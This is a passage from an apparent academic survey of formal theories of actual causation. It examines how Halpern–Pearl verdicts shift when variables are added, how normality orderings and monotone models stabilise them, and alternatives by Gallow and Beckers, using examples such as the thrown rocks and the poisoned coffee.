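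In the prisoner example, where B did not shoot and C fired, N is 1 if A loads and either B shoots or C holds fire. In the old witness, B shoots and C holds fire. With A's loading restored and N reset to 0, the prisoner survives under the first exception, so the witness fails.

Adding the same N also stops X = x from being part of a joint cause under the modified definition. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one, and X = x is no longer a cause under the original definition once N is added. Any event that is only part of a joint cause can therefore lose that status.

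We can call a cause permanent if it survives every conservative extension and destructible if it does not. The examples with a cause under the updated definition then divide as follows:

| Event | Variables in the model | Modified definition | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw at the bottle | the two throws | part of a joint cause | destructible |
| Suzy's throw at the bottle | the throws and hits | cause | permanent |
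| Position of the lamp switch | the switch and both circuits | cause | permanent |
| Flip of the railway switch | the switch and the condition of each track | part of a joint cause | destructible |
| Position A = 1 in Weslake's lamp | the three switches | not a cause | destructible |
| Fred's accident | the accident and Larry | part of a joint cause | destructible |
| Open door of the laboratory | the door and its sensor | cause | permanent |

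Whether a cause is permanent or destructible depends only on whether the model contains an actual-value witness, not on whether the verdict is sensible. The lamp switch and the laboratory door are permanent causes, though the lamp would have been on and the fan would have been running anyway. Suzy's throw is destructible in the coarse model, though nearly everyone agrees that she broke the bottle.

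The existence of N also doesn't justify adding it to a model. To stop Suzy's throw from counting as a cause in the coarse model, N would have to be 1 exactly when Suzy throws and Billy does not, and the bottle would have to shatter if Billy throws or N = 1. These equations correctly predict whether the bottle shatters for every combination of throws. But in the story, the bottle still breaks if somebody catches Billy's rock and leaves Suzy's alone, and no separate event corresponds to N. The override on the machine is different because an engineer can disconnect it and see whether the machine stops when the guard is open.

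A verdict of "not a cause" cannot be made permanent in the same way. If A is not downstream of B, adding a copy of A, like the sensor on the laboratory door, can make A = 1 a permanent cause at any stage of the alternation. On the factory floor, the copy could be a reader that holds the technician's badge during a shift, with the machine shutting down if the reader holds a badge but nobody is on duty. No guard, indicator or override added later can then change the verdict.

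### Halpern's reply

Halpern calls the alternation "disconcerting" but does not think it is a problem. He imagines a child who at first believes that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle. The child later learns that the rock has to hit the bottle, and may then learn about other conditions. Halpern argues that verdicts about causes can and should change as the child understands more. He adds that, in practice, most of the new features we notice are "almost surely irrelevant" to the bottle, except perhaps in highly abnormal circumstances, because we would probably have noticed relevant ones sooner.

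The example of the child gives a good reason to accept that verdicts change, but not that they keep changing back. Once the hits are known, Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause, because his rock never touched an intact bottle. In the sequence of guards and indicators, the modeller also learns something true at each step. But learning about the second guard reverses the verdict without correcting anything the modeller learned from the first indicator.

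The point about abnormal circumstances is true of the new variables, since a guard matters only when it is open and nobody is on duty. But the plain original and updated definitions allow witnesses in which variables are held at values that almost never occur, and the alternation relies on those values. This part of the reply therefore defends a definition that disregards far-fetched witnesses, but not the plain updated definition. Halpern goes on to add a restriction of this kind, based on normality.

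It is plausible that we would have noticed the relevant features of bottles sooner, because people have been breaking bottles for a long time. This is much less plausible for safety equipment. Engineers install cut-outs and overrides for circumstances they hope never to see, and an operator may run a machine for years without learning that an override exists. An investigator who discovers ten guards one at a time, each followed by its override, would change the verdict twenty times. Every variable in these models would stand for a part that someone could test, and every equation would be correct. The equations would also pass Halpern and Hitchcock's test, since an experimenter could confirm each one.

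Halpern has a stronger case than his reply suggests. One reason, which he does not give there, is that the alternation depends on the order of discovery. If the investigator adds each guard together with its override, the technician's presence is never a cause under any of the three definitions. It counts as a cause, or part of one, only in models that include a backup without the mechanism by which it would have worked. Halpern's advice to include variables for the mechanism rules those models out.

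A real machine also has a finite number of guards, and the verdict can alternate forever only if there are always new variables to add. For an investigator with a full parts list, the alternation stops once the last part has been added. If the list includes the badge reader, it stops permanently as soon as the badge reader is in the model. Someone still discovering the parts has a harder problem, because they cannot tell whether there is another guard to find. They can still check whether a verdict of "cause" is permanent by looking in the present model for a witness that uses only actual values.

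## What assumptions about normality stabilise, and what they cost

In Theorem 6.1 the verdict keeps changing because the updated definition allows witnesses in which a guard is open, although in practice the guard is always closed. Halpern proposes to disregard such far-fetched witnesses by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. He and others had introduced this ranking to address a different problem, that people sometimes judge causes differently in stories with the same equations and the same actual values.

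### The poison and the antidote

In an example that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston, Assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind at the last minute and keeps it out of Victim's coffee. Bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let A = 1 if Assassin does not poison the coffee, B = 1 if Bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 if Victim survives. Then A = B = 1, and

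VS = A ∨ B

This equation has the same form as the one for two rocks thrown at a bottle. The original and updated definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, because if the coffee had contained poison, Victim would have survived only with the antidote. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the absence of poison are a joint cause.

Most people would say that the antidote did not cause Victim to survive, but they readily accept that when two rocks strike together, both cause the damage. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values cannot give both verdicts, because the same model fits both stories. *Graded Causation and Defaults*, also by Halpern and Hitchcock, calls this "the problem of isomorphism". McDonald stresses in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that everything the model implies is true of both stories, so the problem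 is not a factual error in the model.

### Ordering worlds

In this approach, a world is an assignment of values to all endogenous variables, and it need not satisfy the equations. A normality ordering compares worlds, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but two worlds may be incomparable. A causal model with such an ordering is called an extended causal model.

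Write s_u for the actual world in context u. The witness world is the one that results from changing X to x′ and holding the variables W at the values w. The extended definition adds one requirement to part (a) of AC2:

witness world ⪰ s_u

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change its exceptional features and leave the routine ones alone.

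In their 2010 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock gave each world a numerical rank, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. Coffee had rank 0 with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 with one of the two, and rank 2 with both. They concluded that the antidote is not a cause, because the witness world is less normal than the actual one. But both worlds have rank 1, since the actual coffee contains only the antidote and the coffee in the witness world contains only the poison. Their ranks therefore allow the witness and make the antidote a cause.

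*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) avoids the difficulty by allowing worlds to be incomparable. Its rule of thumb is that one world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. If some values are more typical and others less, the worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. People typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, so the actual world is less typical in one respect and the witness world in another. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the witness fails because it is not at least as normal as the actual world. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, a result the paper describes as not especially counterintuitive.

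"Normal" can refer to what happens most often, what morality or a policy requires, or how a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work. Experiments suggest that such norms influence causal judgements. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to, and the receptionist has none left to take an important message. Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each person caused the problem. The professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When the story allowed the professor to take pens too, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

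The ordering gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can make any claim of causation false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness world. They think a lawyer who relies on an ordering has to defend it, and can draw on statutes, contracts and the standard of the reasonable person to do so.

### Normality or another variable

A different solution is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison:

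PN = ¬A ∧ B

VS = A ∨ PN

Bodyguard can now affect Victim only through PN, whose actual value is 0. This pathway is idle, so the antidote is not a cause under any of the three definitions, nor part of one under the modified definition. Halpern calls this arguably the better solution. He asks whether we would judge the antidote differently in a society where poisoning was common or accepted. With only the ordering, the antidote would become a cause there, but with PN it would not. The two solutions also give different verdicts on Assassin. In the model with PN and no ordering, his restraint is a cause by itself under all three definitions.

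PN has the same form as ¬L ∧ MD, the dubious variable whose addition meant that the arsonist no longer counted as a cause of the forest fire, but PN stands for a separate event. Neutralization is a chemical reaction that requires poison, and a chemist could block it while leaving both substances in the cup, so PN passes the test of intervention. The coffee case differs in mechanism from the case of two rocks that strike together, regardless of what is normal.

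Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, use examples like this to argue that a theory of causation can do without normality. They require a model to include "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled", and the three-variable model of the coffee leaves some of them out. McDonald sets out the motives for avoiding normality. There are many kinds of norm, and a complete theory would need a way to weigh them when they conflict. If office rules about pens help determine what caused what, causation depends partly on human conventions. Blanchard and Schaffer also argue that a theory that relies on normality is psychologically implausible.

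McDonald agrees with their aim but objects that they do not explain which structure is essential. Her replacement, Evident Mediation, requires a model to include variables that partially mediate the influence of one variable on another. PN is a natural candidate for such a variable, since poison affects Victim both directly and by making the antidote react.

Halpern disagrees that normality is dispensable. He cites the experiments and an example by Livengood in which Jack and Jill both abstain while a Republican wins their district by a landslide. Jack normally votes Republican and Jill normally votes Democrat. Without a normality ordering, the updated definition counts both abstentions as causes of the victory, because if enough other people had switched sides, one more Democratic vote would have changed the result. Halpern argues that voting Democrat would be highly abnormal for Jack but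 not for Jill, so only her abstention is a cause.

This argument leaves out the rest of the witness. Jill's vote matters only if many loyal Republicans also vote Democrat, which is not normal in that district. By the rule of thumb, her witness world is therefore incomparable with the actual one, so her abstention is not a cause either. The example works better when normality is used to grade causes by their most normal witnesses, without excluding any causes. Jill's witness is then more normal than Jack's, because both require similar changes by other voters but Jack's also requires him to vote against his own preference.

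Halpern also notes that nobody has proved that added variables can always replace normality, and suspects that sometimes they cannot. One example is the story in which Assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already in it. No conservative extension can stop the antidote from being a cause, but a normality ordering can if it counts poison without antidote as less normal than what happened. Anyone who denies that the antidote is a cause but also rejects normality must therefore change the definition of causation or dispute the equations.

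Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters that normality is partly subjective. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent objectivity of actual causation, and proposes a single account that unifies normality with the equations. *Graded Causation and Defaults* keeps the two separate, so that the equations alone determine what would happen under an intervention and the normality ordering affects only which of those possibilities count. It argues that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects that the orderings predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgements are firm.

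### When a non-cause stays a non-cause

Halpern and Hitchcock raised the question of stability in 2010. They wrote that a lawyer should be able to object to the use of any one model if the verdict alternates as the models grow larger, but that if the verdict settles, there is strong reason to accept the model at which it settles. Halpern later proved that normality can make verdicts of non-causation settle if the normality ordering meets two conditions.

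Halpern extends the notion of a conservative extension to models with normality orderings. The larger model M′ must be a conservative extension of the original model M in the usual sense, and the two orderings must satisfy a condition he calls CE. CE concerns the worlds that result from setting any of the old variables, in any context, and letting the remaining variables follow their equations. Such a world in M′ must be at least as normal as the actual world of M′ if and only if the corresponding world in M is at least as normal as the actual world of M. Adding variables therefore cannot change whether an old possibility is normal enough to serve as a witness.

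The other condition concerns the new variables. A variable V departs from its equation in a world s if its value in s differs from the value the equation gives in context u when all the other endogenous variables take their values in s. The pair (M, u) respects the equations for V if no world in which V departs from its equation is at least as normal as s_u.

Theorem 6.3 applies when M′ is a conservative extension of M in this stronger sense, X = x is not a cause of φ in (M, u), and (M′, u) respects the equations for every new variable. Under these conditions, either X = x is not a cause of φ in (M′, u), or some smaller part of X = x was already a cause of φ in (M, u).

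To see why, suppose that X = x has a witness in M′. The witness world is at least as normal as the actual one, so every new variable in it has the value that its equation gives. Holding new variables fixed therefore made no difference to that world, and we can drop them from the witness, leaving only old variables. By the lemma on conservative extensions, the reduced witness also satisfies parts (a) and (b) in M, and by CE its world is normal enough in M. So X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2 in M, and only the minimality condition AC3 can prevent it from being a cause there, which happens only if a smaller part of X = x also satisfies AC1 and AC2.

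A single variable has no smaller part that could be a cause, so under the same conditions, a single variable that is not a cause remains a non-cause (Corollary 6.4).

In the factory example, the guard over the blades is closed in every context, so any world where it is open violates the guard's equation. If the normality ordering respects that equation, we cannot use an open guard as a witness, and the technician's presence never becomes a cause of the machine's running. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as happens to Billy's throw when we add the hit variables.

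Halpern proves the theorem for the updated definition, but it does not hold for the original one. Let T = 1 if a technician is in the room, P = 1 if the power is on, and Y = 1 if a lamp is lit, with Y = P and every variable actually 1. The technician has no influence on the lamp. Now add a sensor N = T, and change the equation for Y so that the lamp is lit even without power if T = 1 and N = 0. Suppose that all worlds in which N follows its equation are equally normal and all others are less normal. With P and N held at 0, the lamp is off if T = 0 and lit if T = 1, so the technician's presence is a cause under the original definition. The witness world has T = N = 0, which satisfies the equation for N.

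The proof fails for the original definition because N = 0 satisfies N's equation when T is 0 but not when T returns to 1. The original part (b) still holds N at 0 when T returns to 1. The updated part (b) also covers the case in which N follows its equation. The lamp is then off, so the witness fails.

### Joint causes and the vote scanners

The exception in Theorem 6.3 for smaller parts is necessary, as Halpern shows with Example 6.6. A voter, A, votes for a candidate. Two optical scanners, B and C, record the vote, and D collects their output:

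B = A

C = A

D = B ∧ C

WIN = A ∨ B ∨ D

Every variable has the actual value 1, and all worlds are equally normal. Under the updated definition, B = 1 is a cause of the candidate's win, because with A held at 0 the candidate wins if and only if B is 1. AC3 therefore rules out B = 1 and C = 1 as a joint cause.

We now add D′ = B ∧ ¬A, which is 1 if scanner B records a vote that A did not cast, and set WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D. Worlds in which D′ departs from its equation are less normal than other worlds. B = 1 stops being a cause for the same reason as Billy's throw. When A is set to 0, we can reset D′ to its actual value of 0 under part (b). C is also 0 because it follows A, so D is 0 and the candidate loses.

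The two scanners together still pass the test for causation. With A at 0, the candidate loses if B and C are both 0. If both are set back to 1, D is 1 and the candidate wins, even with D′ reset to 0. Neither scanner is a cause by itself, so B = 1 and C = 1 have become a joint cause. The normality ordering does not exclude the witness world, because that world satisfies the equation for D′.

Finally, we add a variable D″ = D ∧ ¬A, change the equation for WIN to WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D″, and require the ordering to respect the equation for D″ as well. With A at 0, resetting both D′ and D″ to 0 makes the candidate lose regardless of what the scanners record, so there is no longer a joint cause.

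| Added variables | Equation for WIN | B = 1 by itself | B = 1 and C = 1 jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A ∨ B ∨ D | cause | not a cause |
| D′ | A ∨ D′ ∨ D | not a cause | cause |
| D′, D″ | A ∨ D′ ∨ D″ | not a cause | not a cause |

Corollary 6.5 shows that a verdict cannot change from cause to non-cause and back if each conservative extension respects the equations for the variables it adds. If M₂ extends M₁ in this way, M₃ extends M₂ in this way, and X = x is a cause in M₁ and M₃, then X = x is also a cause in M₂.

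The proof applies Theorem 6.3 twice. Suppose X = x were not a cause in M₂. Since it is a cause in M₃, the theorem implies that some smaller part X₁ is a cause in M₂. X₁ cannot be a cause in M₁, because X = x is minimal there. By the theorem again, some still smaller part X₂ must then be a cause in M₁, which also contradicts the minimality of X = x.

A joint verdict can therefore change at most twice, from "not a cause" to "cause" and back, and a single-variable verdict can change at most once, from "cause" to "not a cause". Under the modified definition, no verdict changes in the scanner example. The vote, A = 1, is a but-for cause in all three models because both scanners copy it, and no scanner's record is part of a cause in any of them.

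### The price of stability

Halpern says that respecting the equations is "clearly quite a strong" assumption. Respecting the equation for a variable in effect assumes that what actually happened with that variable is what normally happens. But an ordering ranks worlds by the values of the endogenous variables alone, whatever the context. When Suzy and Billy both throw, for example, the witness for Suzy under the updated definition is a world in which neither throws. That world departs from the equations for both throws, since the context makes both children throw, but two children leaving a bottle alone is not abnormal.

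The assumption is plausible for some variables. Halpern considers adding more potential assassins to the coffee story, each represented by a variable with three values: present and adds poison, present and refrains, or absent. The normal value is "absent", so a world with an extra poisoner is less normal than the actual one. Similarly, it is normal for Larry, the loan shark, not to be waiting for Fred outside the factory, and a world where he is waiting is less normal than the actual one. Halpern argues that variables we do not mention usually have their expected values, which is why we did not notice them.

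An investigator may add a variable precisely because its value was unexpected. Suppose that Billy almost never throws rocks, and that a first model treats his throw as a background condition. Adding a variable BT for his throw makes Suzy's throw a cause under the updated definition, through the witness in which Billy does not throw. A normality ordering that respected the equation for BT would rule out this witness, so Suzy's throw would remain a non-cause, but the ordering would also treat Billy's rare throw as normal.

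#### The modified definition

Under the modified definition, the same condition ensures that adding variables neither creates nor removes causes among the old ones. If M′ is a conservative extension of M that satisfies CE and respects the equations for all the new variables, then a set of old variables is a cause of φ in M′ if and only if it is a cause of φ in M.

An actual-value witness in M is still one in M′, and CE ensures that its world remains normal enough. Conversely, given a witness in M′, we can drop the new variables by the argument for Theorem 6.3, because they follow their equations in the witness world. The same sets of old variables therefore satisfy AC1 and AC2 in both models. The minimal sets among them are also the same, so the two models have the same joint causes, as well as the same single ones, among the old variables.

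In the model of the two rocks, a normality ordering that respects the equations cancels the effect of adding the hit variables, SH and BH. For Suzy's throw to be a cause by itself under the modified definition, we have to hold BH at its actual value of 0 while she does not throw. In that world Billy's rock misses although nothing stops it, which violates the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH. If the ordering respects that equation, it rules out the only witness for Suzy's throw by itself. The two throws are then just parts of a joint cause, as they were before we added SH and BH.

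The table compares verdicts under the plain definitions with verdicts under a normality ordering that respects the equations for the added variables. It assumes that all worlds in which those variables follow their equations are equally normal.

| Candidate | Added variables | Updated, plain | Updated, equations respected | Modified, plain | Modified, equations respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
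| Suzy's throw | SH, BH | cause | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
| Billy's throw | SH, BH | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | part of a joint cause |
| Position of the lamp switch | C₁, C₂ | cause | not a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Technician on duty | X₁, first guard | cause | not a cause | part of a joint cause | not a cause |

The last column repeats the modified definition's verdicts from before we added any variables. We want that result for the lamp and the technician, but not for the rocks, because we added SH and BH to distinguish Suzy from Billy. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw can become a cause by itself only if the ordering treats Billy's unexplained miss as at least as normal as what happened, which an ordering that guarantees stability must not do.

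Rosenberg and Glymour objected to the world in which that miss occurs. The rule of thumb in *Graded Causation and Defaults* tends to support them, because it assumes that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Even if it is more typical for Suzy not to throw, the miss is less typical, so this world and the actual one are incomparable and the witness fails.

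The updated definition handles the rocks better because it allows another witness for Suzy's throw. We can hold BT at 0, and if neither child throws, then SH and BH are both 0, as their equations require. Suzy's throw therefore remains a cause. Billy's is still not one, because part (b) lets us reset BH to 0. Part (b) has no normality test, so Billy's miss can rule out his throw as a cause even though the same miss is too abnormal to serve as a witness for Suzy's. This works only if BT was in the model from the start. If BT is itself a new variable whose equation the ordering respects, Suzy's throw never becomes a cause.

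#### One pattern, two verdicts

The conflict also appears in the orderings that *Graded Causation and Defaults* recommends. In one of its examples, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if the first had not. The variables are FP (the first assassin poisons the drink), BP (the backup poisons it) and D (the victim dies), and the equations are BP = ¬FP and D = FP ∨ BP. To count the first assassin's act as a cause, we hold BP at 0 and set FP to 0. The backup then does nothing, which violates the equation for BP, but the paper ranks this world as more normal than the actual one because people do not normally poison drinks.

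If the first model had left the backup out, the victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, and the poisoning would not have been a cause. Adding BP with the recommended ordering makes the poisoning a cause. That verdict seems right, but Corollary 6.4 rules out this kind of change for orderings that respect the equation for BP.

The story in which Assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there has the same structure. The antidote takes the place of the first poisoning, and the absence of poison takes the place of the backup's poisoning. The witness, a cup with poison but no antidote, also departs from an equation. To get the usual judgements, we have to accept the departure in the backup story and reject it in the antidote story, so no rule that treats all departures from the equations alike can give both judgements.

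A modeller can still apply the condition to some variables and not to others, for example to the guards but not to BH. The theorem then guarantees that non-causes remain non-causes only when the condition applies to the added variables, and the modeller has to defend each choice. Stable verdicts don't show that the choices are good. If an ordering ranks the actual world as more normal than every other world, all the verdicts are stable because nothing is ever a cause.

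The condition is also less needed under the modified definition, where a single-variable verdict can change only from "not a cause" to "cause". Respecting the equations prevents that change. The change would be wrong for the lamp switch but right for Suzy's throw.

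## Definitions and classes of models whose verdicts do not shift

A normality ordering that respects the equations keeps verdicts stable by excluding witnesses. Under the modified definition, it excludes the unwanted witnesses but also the witness for Suzy's throw. Some models don't need such an ordering because their equations guarantee that holding variables at their actual values makes no difference.

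### Models built from "and" and "or"

An equation is monotone if changing one of its inputs from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. "And" and "or" are monotone, but "not" isn't. Standard fault trees contain only "and" and "or" gates, so another component failure can never repair the system.

This is why the modified definition gives equivalent trees the same verdicts on component failures, as Caltais and colleagues proved. The argument works for any acyclic model with two-valued variables and monotone equations. Suppose that Y and all the variables in X are 1, and that we set the variables in X to 0.

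1. If we hold nothing else fixed, no variable rises above its actual value. We can check this in causal order: each variable's inputs have stayed the same or fallen, so a monotone equation cannot raise it.
2. Now hold some other variables, W, at their actual values. By step 1, those values are at least as high as the ones the variables would otherwise take. Every variable downstream therefore ends up at least as high as in step 1.
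3. So if Y is 0 with W held fixed, Y was already 0 in step 1.

A witness therefore never needs to hold any variables fixed. Variables that are actually 0 cannot belong to a cause of Y = 1, because raising them cannot lower Y, so AC3 excludes them. The causes of Y = 1 are the minimal but-for sets, meaning sets of variables where changing all of them removes the outcome but changing only some does not.

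Conservative extensions preserve but-for dependence. If the larger model is also monotone, a set of old variables is therefore a cause of Y = 1 in the larger model if and only if it is a cause in the smaller one. Conservative extensions in general are not guaranteed to preserve joint causes or verdicts of non-causation. At the Utrecht lock, for example, if the electricity, the public and the operator all fail, the joint causes made up of component failures are {EF, PF} and {EF, OF}, whether or not the model has a variable for the alert.

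Monotone equations also make it unnecessary to search for a suitable W. In a fault tree, one checks whether the system fails with all the candidate components repaired, and then with each left unrepaired in turn. Caltais and colleagues show that this check takes polynomial time under the modified definition, while the problem is NP-complete under the other two.

Under the two older definitions, the verdict still depends on the gates. Under the original definition, a failure is a cause if a path of failed gates leads from it to the system's failure, provided that no "and" gate on the path shares an input with an "or" gate on the path. The updated definition adds that the system must still fail when every other input to the "or" gates on the path is 0. Only 10 of 54 real-world trees in a benchmark had any paths with this kind of sharing.

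Verdicts no longer depend on the gates if no component or gate feeds more than one gate. A minimal cut set is a set of component failures that together bring the system down, when no smaller subset of them would. In a tree without shared inputs, a component failure is a cause under both older definitions exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose members all failed. Minimal cut sets depend only on the tree's logical function, so two equivalent trees without shared inputs always get the same verdicts.

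The result for the modified definition does not cover joint causes that include new variables. Suppose that a system fails exactly when component A fails, so S = A, and that A and another component, C, have both failed. Add a gate G that copies A, and let

S = A ∧ (G ∨ C)

The new model is monotone and a conservative extension, since S still equals A unless someone intervenes on G. But setting both G and C to 0 now makes S = 0, while setting only one of them to 0 does not. So C = 1 has become part of a joint cause, although repairing C never made any difference to the system. Adding a component can have the same effect as adding a gate. In the factory machine example, adding the guard made the technician's presence part of a joint cause.

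A more serious drawback is that monotone models cannot represent the examples that motivated adding variables. The equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH is not monotone, because Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Redefining BH so that 1 means "Billy's rock does not hit" only moves the negation into the bottle's equation. Suzy's hit shatters the bottle directly and also stops Billy's rock from shattering it, and no relabelling can give those two influences the same direction. The lamp with two circuits has the same feature. In monotone models, therefore, the modified definition never wrongly turns a switch into a cause, but it also never distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. An engineer can safely use a standard fault tree to look for causes only if no failure can prevent another.

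### Gallow's inessential variables

J. Dmitri Gallow allows negation and changes the definition of actual causation. In *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021), the verdict on whether C caused E stays the same when an inessential variable is removed from the model. An earlier version, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018), explains in detail which variables are inessential.

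Gallow treats a variable with no causes in the model, such as a throw, as exogenous, and he allows exogenous variables to be causes. A variable's parents are the variables in its equation, and it is their child. There are then two ways to be inessential:

- An exogenous variable is inessential if one can replace it with its actual value throughout the model and every equation can still produce every value of its variable.
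- An endogenous variable is inessential if it has one parent and at most one child, the parent is not also a parent of that child, and one can substitute its equation into the child's equation with the same proviso.

The proviso excludes equations that have become constant. If Billy throws and we replace BT with 1 in BS = ST ∨ BT, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, so BT is essential there.

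The Halpern–Pearl definitions are sensitive even to inessential variables. Suppose that Suzy's throw itself stops Billy's rock from hitting, perhaps because her rock deflects his:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬ST

BS = SH ∨ BH

When both children throw, holding BH at 0 makes Suzy's throw a cause under all three definitions. But BT is inessential, and replacing it with 1 gives BH = ¬ST. BH then has one parent and one child, and ST affects the bottle only through SH and BH, so BH is inessential too. Removing it leaves SH = ST and BS = SH ∨ ¬ST. Suzy's throw is no longer a cause under any of the three, because the bottle shatters whenever ST = 0, whatever we hold fixed.

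#### Chains of dependence and defaults

Gallow's solution works even if the model leaves out the backup. He says that a variable Y locally depends on X if changing X in Y's equation, with the other inputs held at their actual values, would change Y. In the reduced model, BS locally depends on SH, because BS equals SH when ST has its actual value of 1. SH in turn locally depends on ST. A chain of local dependence therefore leads from the throw to the shattering, whether or not the model includes BH.

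Critics of Lewis's definition pointed out that such chains are too easy to find. Suppose a boulder breaks loose, a hiker sees it coming and ducks, and the boulder misses. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it is odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Gallow therefore distinguishes default values from deviant ones. A default value represents a state that persists if nothing acts on it, such as a neuron not firing or a person staying alive. A deviant value represents a departure from such a state.

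In the 2018 version, a single event causes another if some path between them meets three conditions:

- Each value on the path depends on the one before. Local dependence is enough if both values are deviant. Otherwise the later value must change when one intervenes on the earlier one and lets everything else respond.
- The first and last values are deviant.
- If the path's influence also travels by a second route, which leaves the path at one variable and rejoins it at another, the values of both those variables are deviant.

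In the model with hit variables, Suzy's throw is a cause because her throw, her hit and the shattering are all deviant. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock fails to hit whether or not he throws. The boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival, because survival is a default.

The values in the middle of a path may be defaults, and Gallow argues that invariance requires allowing this. Suppose that Dalton disables a museum's alarm and James then steals the jewels, which the alarm would have prevented. The alarm's silence is a default, so Dalton's act would not be a cause under a stricter theory that requires every step to be deviant. But the alarm variable has one parent and one child, so it is inessential. Once we remove it, the theft depends directly on Dalton's act, and the act is a cause even under the stricter theory.

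Invariance also explains the condition about second routes. Suppose that a button controls a relay, and the relay selects one of two circuits to a lamp. With K = 1 if someone presses the button and F = 1 if the relay is energised, the equations are

F = ¬K

C₁ = ¬F

C₂ = F

Y = C₁ ∨ C₂

Someone has pressed the button, so F = 0, C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0 and Y = 1. Each value on the path from K through F and C₁ to Y depends on the one before, but a second path runs from F to Y through C₂. F has its default value, so pressing the button is not a cause of the light. Without the third condition, pressing the button would be a cause, but it would no longer be one if we removed the inessential variable C₁. Y would then have to depend directly on F, but the lamp is on for both values of F.

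#### How this differs from conservative extension

Gallow's invariance and stability under conservative extensions cover different changes to a model:

| Added variable | Conservative extension? | Inessential? |
|---|---|---|
| SF, the flight of Suzy's rock, between her throw and the window | yes | yes |
| SH and BH, added to the model with only the two throws | yes | no, because SH has two children and BH has two parents |
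| N, the sensor that copies the laboratory door | yes | no, because the door also affects the fan's equation directly |
| F, the relay, added between the button and both circuits | yes | no, because it has two children |
| BT, added to a model with hit variables in which BH = ¬SH | no, because the models disagree in contexts where Billy does not throw | yes |

Removing an inessential endogenous variable always reverses a conservative extension of the simplest kind, in which the modeller inserts a variable into a single arrow or adds one at the end of a path. Removing an exogenous variable need not reverse a conservative extension, because the smaller model has to agree with the larger one only when that variable has its actual value, whereas a conservative extension requires agreement in every context.

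Gallow's verdict changes in the relay case. Without F, the equations are C₁ = K and C₂ = ¬K, and the second route branches off the path at the button. Pressing the button is an event, so it is presumably deviant, which makes it a cause of the light. When F is added, it is no longer a cause. Under the modified definition, pressing the button is a cause in both models.

The verdicts on the two throws also differ between models. Without the hit variables, neither throw alone makes a difference, and Gallow counts them as joint causes. With the hit variables, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Gallow replies to a similar case that the small model is incorrect because it represents the two events as acting along separate paths. But the small model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on its variables. Gallow therefore requires more of a correct model than accurate predictions, and much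 of the instability that Halpern found becomes a dispute about which models are correct.

#### What the theory gives up

Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, criticise the published version for its verdicts on switches. Under that version, if flipping a railway switch is deviant, the flip is a cause of the train's arrival. If the flip is not deviant, it cannot be a cause of the train's taking the right-hand track, since only deviant events can be causes. They also describe Paula, who normally drives through a tunnel to cross the mountains but takes the mountain pass when the tunnel is closed. She crosses the mountains either way, but the closure counts as a cause of her crossing because it is deviant.

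The requirement that effects be deviant also rules out simple prevention. If one neuron stops another from firing, the theory implies that nothing caused the second neuron's silence. Gallow considers adding but-for dependence as a second sufficient condition for causation, which would make prevention a case of causation again without losing invariance. However, it would also bring back causes that the theory excludes. Suppose Bob promises to water Alice's plant while she is away but does not, and the plant dies. Carlos, another neighbour, makes no promise and does not water it either. If only breaking a promise is deviant, Bob's omission is a cause and Carlos's is not. But the plant's death depends on each omission, so with the added condition both are causes.

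A later theory, presented in Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* (2022), allows for prevention and gives rules for tracing an event's consequences through a model. One may ignore default consequences, but after including one, one has to trace everything that follows from it until the branches rejoin. Gallow promises that adding variables will never require retracting the theory's claims of causation. This can hold only for certain kinds of variable, because it fails when the relay is added. Without the relay, we can trace the effect of pressing the button through C₁ and ignore the idle circuit. With the relay, the trace has to pass through F = 0, a default, so we must also include C₂. The lamp is on either way, so we must retract the claim that pressing the button caused the light.

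### Dependence in a simplified model

Beckers keeps the set of variables fixed and simplifies the arrows between them. On his 2025 definition, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some permissible simplification of the model. Simplifying means deleting arrows, and where the equation no longer determines a variable's value, the variable may take more than one value. Each deletion must leave some variable with one fewer ancestor. The simplification must preserve every dependence that held in the actual situation and create as little new dependence as the remaining arrows allow. The motive is that someone unsure of a model's details should take seriously any simpler structure compatible with the data.

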